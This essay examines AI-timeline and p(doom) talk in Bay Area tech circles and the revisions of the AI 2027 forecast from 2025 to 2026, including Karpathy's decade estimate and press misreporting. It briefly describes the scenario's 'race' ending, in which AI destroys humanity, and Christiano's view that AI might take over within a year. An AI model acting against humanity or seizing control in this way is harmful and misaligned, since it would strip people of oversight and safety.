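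Smith may have left the question out because it had not yet reached these parties, or because he didn't find it interesting. Either way, his account suggests why it would spread easily. People who all agree that AI will replace most jobs can still argue about when. The question also suits people who are there partly to network, because they can use it to get a stranger talking about work without asking directly for a job or an investment.

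### "So what's your p-doom?"

The clearest report from San Francisco is about p-doom, the companion question to timelines. In *The doom scale*, an opinion column for the Israeli business publication Calcalist, Levin describes a party in a mansion shared by ten people who all worked in technology, most of them in AI, at companies that included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Shortly after Levin started talking to a group in the living room, somebody asked, "So what's your p-doom?" Levin had worked at an AI startup for almost a year and had often heard people use the question as a casual opening at social gatherings.

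Levin, a startup employee at a mansion full of technology workers, and Marantz, a magazine reporter among Berkeley researchers, show that p(doom) was small talk on both sides of the Bay. There is less evidence that people in San Francisco opened conversations with timelines, though anyone who asks a stranger for the probability of catastrophe probably also wants to know when to expect it.

Two guests who both say "2030" expect advanced AI at the same time, but if one gives a p(doom) of 2% and the other 60%, they disagree greatly about how likely it is to end in disaster. The two answers are also related, because someone who thinks AI can be made safe, but only slowly, should have a higher p(doom) if their timelines are short.

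A p(doom) is even harder to check than a date. A prediction that AGI will certainly arrive by 2030 will turn out to be right or wrong. But if someone gives a 20% chance of extinction, humanity's survival wouldn't prove them wrong, because they already considered it the more likely outcome, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the estimate. So people can get attention for a p(doom) for years with little risk of embarrassment.

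People also repeat these percentages without the details or reasoning behind them. A reader commented below Smith's essay that it was incredible how much money was going into a technology that "experts in the field" gave a 10% chance of ending all life. The reader did not say which experts gave that estimate or what period it covered. Levin's column goes on to connect this kind of small talk with investment.

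### The parties in satire

In 2022 Scott Alexander began a series of comic sketches about Bay Area house parties, in which the narrator wanders from one absurd startup founder to the next. AI barely appears in the first, *Every Bay Area House Party*. When the narrator can't get the music turned down, he regrets that nobody listened to Eliezer Yudkowsky in time. In the second, *Another Bay Area House Party*, he meets people in OpenAI T-shirts, whom he calls the "AI Circle". He explains that every such party needs one, along with groups for effective altruists and urbanists. One woman thinks AI has already taken over art and will take over science next, and a man asks whether she expects a fast takeoff. In the third, *Even More Bay Area House Party*, two people in Anthropic shirts argue about how to keep AIs permanently happy, and the narrator is glad that the AI Circle never changes.

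Nobody asks about timelines in these three sketches or in three later ones, the last from 2026. The closest example is in *Press Any Key For Bay Area House Party* (2025), where an effective altruist is trying to prevent a "Muskpocalypse" that is forty-seven years away. The narrator can think of about five possible Muskpocalypses, but none that would take so long. The joke depends on readers finding forty-seven years a silly length of time to wait for a catastrophe.

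The AI Circle joke works only if readers recognise the habit, so it is decent evidence that a huddle of people discussing AI was a familiar sight at these parties by about the time of ChatGPT's release. Some readers clearly took the sketches as a description of real life. *Welcome to Taco Tuesday*, a guide by people who host regular dinners, cites the first sketch when it warns that too many house parties offer nothing to do but talk. A later imitation, *Every Bay Area "Walled Compound"* by davekasten, is set at a Berkeley conference venue and thanks Alexander and several other people who had written similar pieces.

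Satire is poor evidence of how often anything happens, though. Alexander could build a scene around a remark he had heard once and leave out a question he heard every night because it was too dull to be funny. He also exaggerates, as with the urbanists in his second sketch who want to ban windows. The fact that his AI Circle doesn't ask about timelines therefore doesn't show that the question was rare. Alexander's readers knew the vocabulary. One of them, impressed by the jokes in a later instalment, wrote that if Alexander had managed them without AI, this might seriously lengthen the reader's AGI timelines.

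### A party based on the satire

In the summer of 2023, while working temporarily in the Bay Area, Ricki Heicklen borrowed a friend's house and threw a party themed on Alexander's sketches. Heicklen (2024) reports in *Contra Ngo et al. "Every 'Every Bay Area House Party' Bay Area House Party"* that sixty people came, according to a betting market on attendance. Guests wore tags showing their name, job title and LessWrong karma, the score users earn from other people's votes.

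The name tags were a joke that works only among people who know that karma matters. They also show that this community had more direct ways to display standing than a forecast. The hosts had prepared an "Estimathon", a game in which players answer numerical questions with a range, but few people played. One reader of Heicklen's account preferred the phrase "time to AGI, in weeks" to what the reader called the usual habit of answering in years.

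One guest was an Orthodox rabbi who had never heard of the rationalist community or effective altruism, and people gathered round to explain. Another guest suggested starting further back, then asked whether the rabbi had read two particular books by the philosopher Peter Singer or only the famous essay. Heicklen and a friend tried to tell them that the rabbi didn't know any of these names, but they didn't seem to understand. The rabbi eventually said that, from what he had heard, people in these groups gave a tenth of their earnings to charity, went on pilgrimages to conferences, and believed that a superhuman power would bring either total destruction or universal peace. He said it sounded a little like a cult, and several guests excitedly agreed.

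The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote an embellished version of the same evening, *Every "Every Bay Area House Party" Bay Area House Party*. In it, a group of alignment researchers surrounds a guest and asks what part of her model rules out "FOOM", an AI's sudden, runaway improvement of itself. She looks more and more uncomfortable and escapes when one of them pauses for breath. The narrator avoids such conversations by wearing an amulet that reads "Allergic to Talking About AI".

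Neither account can show how often people were cornered like this. But the amulet is the sort of joke people make about conversations they have had too many times. The researchers in Ngo's scene want the woman to explain her reasoning as well as give a date.

### What researchers found

Social scientists were studying the community in the same years. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday, asked how people in AI safety build and maintain their community through social, intellectual and organisational practices. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities:

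- building a community online, through forums and career advice
- forecasting AI
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human existence, had merged into one community. Its efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforced each other. They illustrated a typical path with an invented student who joins a university society, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about the future of AI and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

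The study treats forecasting as something that helps hold the community together, as well as something its members produce. One can infer from this that a newcomer who learns to discuss timelines also learns which reports to read and whose opinions people respect. None of the four activities is a dinner or a party, so the study can't show whether guests treat someone differently after hearing their predicted date. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced a talk by Ahmed on this work and on a second project about how alignment researchers do their jobs.

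To get people's own opinions, the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, to answer as far as possible from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. People at parties don't get that instruction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is a written record of who first said what, which party guests lack when they repeat a predicted date.

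### "You can see the future first in San Francisco"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that begins, "You can see the future first in San Francisco." OpenAI had dismissed him from its Superalignment team that April over an alleged leak. He wrote that within a year local talk had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters and then to trillion-dollar ones, and that boardroom plans gained another zero every six months.

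At that rate the plans would have reached $100 trillion by the middle of 2025, close to the world's annual economic output. The sentence makes more sense as a report of what people were saying than as a trend. In a note at the front, Aschenbrenner lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". He also thanks, among others, Carl Shulman, whose median had once been 2083, and Holden Karnofsky, who ranked near the top of Clarke's deference survey, for "formative discussions".

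Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. He argued for this in a chapter called "Counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Readers can check such a count wherever they live. But in a passage from the introduction, reproduced on Rose-Hulman's slides *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), he also wrote that perhaps a few hundred people had "situational awareness", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, and that the rest of the world would wake up before long.

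Aschenbrenner comes very close to saying that timelines confer status. If only a few hundred people understand what is coming, anyone who shares their date appears to belong to a small, well-informed group, while a later date appears uninformed. He may have been right that laboratory staff knew more, since they used new systems before other people did. But the people he described also talked to one another constantly, so their agreement could have come from the evidence, the gossip, or both.

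Outsiders largely accepted Aschenbrenner as an insider. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treated the essay as a way to share his "insider" awareness, but allowed that he could quite possibly be wrong. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that he relied on a lot of speculation, but recommended the essay as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. That description was fair, so Silicon Valley readers who felt the essay confirmed their views were partly reading a summary of their own conversations.

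Some readers did adopt his framework. *How did Leo do?*, a later Effective Altruism Forum assessment of his predictions, includes advice for people who had "anchored" on the framework, or used it as the starting point for their own estimates.

In June 2024, Axios described Aschenbrenner as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI, though the firm gives its founding date as September 2024. It is based in San Francisco and shares its name, Situational Awareness, with the essay. By 2026 the name was familiar enough for Alexander to use it in *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*. A man searching for spiritual guidance says he has heard of a group called Situational Awareness that has something to do with consciousness, and the narrator tells him it is an investment firm.

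### What an answer tells the listener

If a guest at one of these parties predicts that advanced AI will arrive in 2027, a listener might draw several conclusions about the guest, some better supported by evidence than others.

A listener may conclude that a guest who names a year for advanced AI knows the field. Participants clearly noticed who had the shared background, as the rabbi discovered. In *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, a character leaves AI because he is tired of the industry's cliques, but finds that geologists have their own "ingroup tells and shibboleths". No witness says that a date works as a shibboleth, a word or custom that reveals whether a person belongs, so this is an inference. Anyone can memorise a year, so a guest who responds "Timelines to what?" has probably shown more knowledge than one who answers at once.

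A listener may also infer from an early date that the guest has access to an AI laboratory. This inference has the best support, because Aschenbrenner himself said that the people aware of what was coming were in the laboratories, and The New Atlantis presented his forecast as inside knowledge. A listener can usually ask where someone works, so the date matters more when the guest can't discuss the work, because an unexplained early year then seems to hint at something secret.

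An early date is a less clear sign that a person takes the risks seriously. Smith thought that worrying about AGI gave people a sense of purpose, which suggests that the worry earned some respect. But a guest who says "2027" may be delighted rather than worried. A person's p(doom) tells a listener more about how frightened they are, which may be one reason people came to ask the two questions together.

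The last possible conclusion concerns allegiance. By 2023 people in AI called the camp opposed to those who wanted more caution effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its supporters want the technology to advance as fast as possible. *Bride Of Bay Area House Party* opens with the narrator choosing between parties given by housing activists, investors, accelerationists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and people who study progress. He avoids the accelerationists because of rumours about consent violations and because "they don't know when to stop". The joke suggests that readers recognised the camps and associated them with different parties. Some people also said that certain rationalist hosts kept accelerationists out, but one person who had believed this later thought it was probably untrue.

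The idea that people used dates to tell the camps apart is a weak inference, because both camps had reasons to expect AGI soon. Aschenbrenner expected it early, wrote about its dangers and set up a firm to invest in AI. A listener could not have worked out which camp he belonged to from his date alone.

How much a date reveals about the person who gives it also depends on how many other people give the same one. At a hypothetical party of 60 guests, 12 work at AI laboratories. At first, 9 of those 12 would say "2027", but only 3 of the other 48 would. A listener who hears "2027" from a stranger can be 75% sure that the stranger works at a laboratory, because 12 guests give that answer and 9 of them do. A year later, everyone has read the same essay, and 36 of the other 48 say "2027" too. Now 45 guests give that answer and still only 9 of them work at a laboratory, so the chance that the stranger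 does is 20%, the same as before the stranger spoke.

These numbers are invented, but they show why an early date could lose its value as a sign of inside knowledge just as the question became popular. Guests might still give an early date to avoid seeming uninformed. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used San Francisco house parties as shorthand for very short timelines.

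## 2025 to 2026: AI 2027, Karpathy's decade and the revision of public dates

In the first essay of her newsletter, published in 2025, Toner recalled that Open Philanthropy had used 8,500 words in 2016 to defend a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Before ChatGPT, she wrote, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing, while people with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. By 2025, even a timeline called "long" would have counted as short before ChatGPT.

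A reader objected that this was true only of the people Toner knew in technology circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought technologists knew too little physics to see how hard the job was.

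### A scenario with a year in its title

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 its AI agents can order a burrito but struggle to attract users. Coding automation comes in early 2026. During 2027 the company develops AI that can do all its coding, uses it to speed up research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the AI destroys humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which things go better.

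AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. By their own count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

AI 2027 gave critics more to check than almost any earlier AGI forecast, but the year was the easiest part to repeat. Alexander tried to qualify it on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and other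 team members had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

Many readers never saw that explanation. The scenario had a year in its title, dated chapters and events told as if they had happened, while the medians were in a blog post and a technical supplement. The group added the explanation to the scenario on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

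### The estimates behind the story

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that could do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it had research engineers. People might still have to choose which research to do.

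Their first method extended a trend that METR had measured in the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 a leading model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic thought this length was doubling every four and a half months. Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take about a month and a half of working time, which is ten doublings away. At a steady pace ten doublings take 45 months, until the end of 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 29 months, until August 2027. They considered the two trends roughly equally likely, though the choice between them moves the date by more than a year. Their full calculation also allowed for cost, speed and the help AI would give its own developers.

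The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both people and AI systems can attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would beat nearly all the human attempts, then added time for each remaining difference between the test and real work. Finally, each forecaster gave an overall estimate that allowed for factors the methods left out. The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

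| Forecaster | Task-length trend | RE-Bench plus remaining gaps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the overall medians is 2027. Lifland gave the superhuman coder at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2050.

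FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published its slower estimate in the same document. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, roughly accepted the others' date for mastering RE-Bench but thought the rest would take much longer. They disagreed most about working without quick feedback, for which FutureSearch allowed 14 more months. AI systems learn coding partly from automatic tests that mark their answers. For a task that takes a person six months, Schwarz doubted that developers could build a capable AI in much less time, because they would need time to produce examples or check results. FutureSearch added 8 months for very large programs, 7 for making the agents cheap and fast enough, and 10 for other problems, such as getting a team of agents to communicate.

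These differences come to 39 months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch then added about another year to its overall estimate because governments might intervene, or companies might have setbacks or care more about selling products than automating their own research. Readers can accept or reject each of these delays separately, which they couldn't do if given only the date 2033.

### The dates move later

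Within five weeks of publication, Lifland had changed the calculations in response to criticism. His medians from the two methods shifted two years later, to 2029 and 2030. The group also found a bug that had made the model's median about nine months too early. In one example, the program had AI making progress 3.06 times as fast, when the intended formula gave 1.87.

The AI Futures Project later listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, by which it meant Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

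| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the move to 2033 to corrections in the model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. His move to 2035 followed early results from a new model. Kokotajlo attributed his August change to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In February 2025 he had said that the RE-Bench argument had persuaded him to move from 2027 to 2028, but that it had probably done so because recent events had already shaped his intuitions.

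### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also led AI work at Tesla, became the best-known proponent of a later date. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 17 October 2025, Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away. He meant AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy explained that he had 15 years of experience with predictions, averaged things out, and felt that the answer was a decade. His estimate is the intuition of someone who knows the field well, with no calculation that others can rerun.

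Karpathy gave reasons for expecting slow progress. He compared AI agents to interns who could not yet do most of the work. While writing nanochat, a minimal copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, he found that coding models kept trying to replace his unusual design with the standard one. He also thought AI needed to improve in many areas at once, and he expected these improvements to come at about the same rate as in the past.

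Mowshowitz suspected that the real disagreement was over this last assumption. AI was already speeding up AI research and investment was enormous, so he could not see why the ten years after 2025 should resemble the ten before it. A decade seemed to him "like an eternity" for useful agents, and slow but less unreasonable for full AGI.

The day after the interview came out, Karpathy wrote on X that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with "your neighborhood SF AI house party" or a reader's Twitter feed, but still optimistic compared with a growing number of AI sceptics. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes the remark in full. Dividing his ten-year estimate by five to ten gives one to two years, so on his figures, people at the parties expected AGI between October 2026 and October 2027.

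Karpathy's remark is good evidence that readers would recognise the stereotype, but it is not a measurement. He did not report asking any guests for their dates or what they meant by AGI. The top of the range he gave is twice the bottom, and he grouped the parties with social media, where bold predictions spread most easily. He was also joking, and a larger contrast makes the joke work better.

Still, guests could have picked up such dates from prominent people. Elon Musk had predicted AGI for 2025 or 2026, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Guests could also have taken 2027 from the scenario's title, but not from its authors' medians. Kokotajlo's median was then about four years away and Lifland's nearly eight, so Karpathy's wait was only about two and a half times as long as Kokotajlo's. Karpathy had supposedly refuted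 *AI 2027*, but in November Lifland, one of its co-authors, moved his median to 2035, the year Karpathy's decade ends, though the two men defined AGI somewhat differently.

Few people in the technology business heard Karpathy's interview as optimistic. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that it had sent "shockwaves" through the industry. The chief executive of TradeFox, a prediction-market aggregator, wrote that if this interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. John Coogan, a technology podcaster, described "whiplash", because the AI pioneer Richard Sutton had called large language models a dead end only weeks before. Karpathy protested that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". By the standards of 2016 he was right, because his date fell just before Open Philanthropy's 2036, but by 2025 such a date, offered as a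 best guess, sounded like a loss of confidence in AI.

FutureSearch counted the interview and the later dates of the *AI 2027* forecasters as weak evidence for its own slower view. But Schwarz said his own estimate was closer to the house party's than to Karpathy's, or even to his company's median. The company's published number combined several people's estimates, so the difference wasn't dishonest, but it shows that a published date may not be what the person presenting it believes.

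Karpathy soon praised newer systems without giving a new date for AGI. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted him on Claude Fable 5, which Karpathy thought could write custom software on request and run "giant research projects".

### "From 2027 to 2034"

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers presented the results as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Another passage of the article, carried in Briefly's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, described timelines as "a fixture" in AI safety communities and reported growing doubts that AGI was close.

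In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some of their articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and several compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Reporters had also taken the default results on the new model's website, which used Lifland's inputs, and attributed them to Kokotajlo. The page labelled the inputs as Lifland's, but the group changed the default anyway. It also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

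Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030 since the scenario came out. Despite this correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported on 12 October 2026 that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 that January, a delay of seven years instead of two or three. The report was also out of date, because the group had spent 2026 moving its estimates earlier.

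### Back to 2027

The first change came in April with *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group was now forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

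METR's newer results were the main reason. The forecasters had assumed that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the views of some company researchers they respected, who still said in public and in private that they expected automated AI research even sooner. The forecasters wrote that this "does count for something".

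In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had added two ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on how much AI was speeding up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both gave nearly the same date as the old method, and became somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The AI Futures Project conceded in a footnote that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

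Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

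On 10 November the group published an update whose title described the intelligence explosion as looking likely in 2027 "after all". In August, Kokotajlo had put the 50% point for a Superhuman AI Researcher just before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty, and the other simple methods gave dates as late as mid-2028. The forecasters who gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 again had a median for AGI in the scenario's year, 2027.

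Others also revised their estimates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reported that Patel, who had interviewed Karpathy a year earlier, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, one of the people respondents to the 2022 deference survey named most often, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Good forecasting or a postponed prophecy

Forecasters regard revising their dates as part of the job. FutureSearch called tracking change over time "the beauty of public forecasting" and cared less about whether any single forecast proved accurate. The AI Futures Project now plans to update its estimates every quarter. The newspaper coverage instead presented the revision as a man postponing his predicted end of the world because it was not arriving on schedule.

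The newspapers were wrong about the numbers, but the suspicion behind the story is reasonable. In its January correction, the AI Futures Project listed the beliefs it still held, including that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built and might be built soon. This belief can survive however often the group changes its dates, just as a believer in a failed prophecy could keep the doctrine and change the date.

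A forecaster can keep moving their median date for AGI later in good faith. If they give AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, their median will always be about six and a half years away, so the date will move a year later with each year that passes without AGI.

Asking this forecaster for the chance that AGI arrives by a fixed date is more revealing. If the date is ten years away, the answer is 65%. After one year without AGI, it should be 61%. The forecaster expects this small fall nine times out of ten and a jump to 100% the tenth time, so the expected change is zero. Someone who still says 65% after a year without AGI has postponed the event without admitting it. Critics should therefore track a forecaster's probability for a fixed date, although few people at a party will offer one.

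Kokotajlo's median moved two or three years later in nine months, much more than the passage of time alone would explain. He had lost some confidence in the early dates and said so. The 2026 revisions then moved the date earlier again, which someone who was only protecting a failed prediction would have little reason to do.

The record suggests that Lifland and Kokotajlo both changed their minds too slowly. A forecaster who fully accounts for each piece of news should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Yet Lifland's recorded median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Kokotajlo's moved later four times in a row from February 2025, then earlier in each of the three updates of 2026. Several pieces of news may simply have pointed the same way, but Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the whole community in November 2026.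 He wrote that many people's new dates looked like corrections for earlier failures to update, and that they should have made much of the change months before. He also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

Another test is whether people respond equally to evidence on both sides. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, called the November updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He had recently published an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it, so he was publicly revising his own position towards a later date.

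Part of METR's evidence came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much AI sped up their work, by October as much as twelvefold. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and Tadepalli had used a more cautious factor of seven. He now calculated that if seven were right, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers how much staff or computing power they would trade for the latest AI, and their answers implied a factor of only about 1.3. Tadepalli added that Google DeepMind had caught up in public models without showing the same acceleration, and that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon master every other kind of work. Anyone who had moved their date earlier after reading METR, and who found these arguments sound, should have moved it at least partway back.

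A revision is also easier to trust if the forecaster keeps the same target and says in advance what should happen along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions. *AI 2027* did include them, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own accuracy in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group was less consistent about its target. In April 2025 it was forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive, from that December a slightly weaker Automated Coder, and in November 2026 mainly a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August it also began to assume that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. The group explained each change, and its series of AGI medians is steadier to follow, but newspaper readers had little chance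 of keeping up.

None of these tests rules out social influence. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. But ChatGPT came out that November, and he may have learned things inside the company that justified an earlier date.

The forecast of November 2026 can be tested soon. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the whole group will have been wrong about something it called likely. A good forecaster can make one such mistake. It would be more damaging if the next update gave the same odds for 2028 without explaining the mistake.

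## 2025 to 2026: how dates steer money and careers, and the case for asking less

People have to choose jobs and award grants before anyone can check the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. One of the few accounts of a date settling a funding question comes from a LessWrong commenter, who recalled discussing human intelligence enhancement with more than five people connected to funders of work on catastrophic risks and said they all replied, more or less, that it didn't matter because timelines were short.

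The commenter was relying on memory, named nobody and had a grievance, believing that a "largely vibes-based consensus" had captured nearly all the money for reducing such risks. Still, the funders may have had a point, because if the method involves selecting embryos, the children need about twenty years to grow up before they can help. But a funder who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within those twenty years should cut the project's expected value by 80%, not to zero. The remaining fifth may or may not be worth the price, and a funder who rejects the project only because "timelines are short" hasn't worked out whether it is.

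Another commenter replied that the arguments for short timelines were weaker than their supporters usually assumed, but that AGI was still likely enough to come soon to be worth acting on. That is a good reason to spend heavily on preparing for AGI to arrive soon, but it doesn't justify spending nothing on the possibility that it arrives much later.

### Jobs, doctorates and a crosswalk

According to Marketplace's report on the San Francisco picnic in October 2026, Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit that paid a third as much. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, was questioning her plans for a PhD. Everyone the reporter spoke to expressed a similar urgency, but only a couple of dozen people came, and they had chosen to spend a Sunday afternoon discussing how to slow AI down.

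Marketplace quotes none of them giving a date. Khoriaty's stated reason was that "the world is at risk", which could persuade someone to change jobs whether the danger was five years away or thirty. Gunasekaran's doubts are easier to connect with timelines, because a PhD takes years. Nobody in the story mentions savings or children, so it isn't evidence that short timelines have changed how people in San Francisco save or plan families.

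Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, said he now crosses the road while cars are still coming, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. If being hit is fatal, the bet breaks even for someone with a billion seconds, or about 32 years, left to live. Callender correctly said it wouldn't be worth it if he had a lot more time left, but a healthy 55-year-old who had never heard of AGI could accept the same bet. The one in 100 million figure is more doubtful, because it seems very low for stepping in front of moving cars.

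The philosopher Toby Ord has said he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. The book came out in time and drew people into the field. Afterwards he thought there wasn't time to write another, because a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and reach enough readers to matter. He later decided he had given this argument too much weight. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book kept about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

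### What a six-week delay buys

Forecasters also use their models to judge policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project moved from predicting when superintelligence would arrive to proposing when it should. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wanted to delay it to 2040 by slowing research, making the laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, so the group had some reason to expect policymakers to listen. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had also set target dates, but he wanted to speed up AI's arrival.

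On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks because he wanted time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had led to the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gave January as the earliest that training would start.

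The next day the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, while the company's other research continues. Lifland thought the model behind the estimate slightly understated the effect.

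The estimate of two or three days can be this precise even though the arrival date is uncertain by years, because it measures the difference between a future with the delay and one without it. Predicting AI's arrival a year too early in both futures would hardly affect that difference, but a mistake about how much pretraining contributes to progress would affect it directly.

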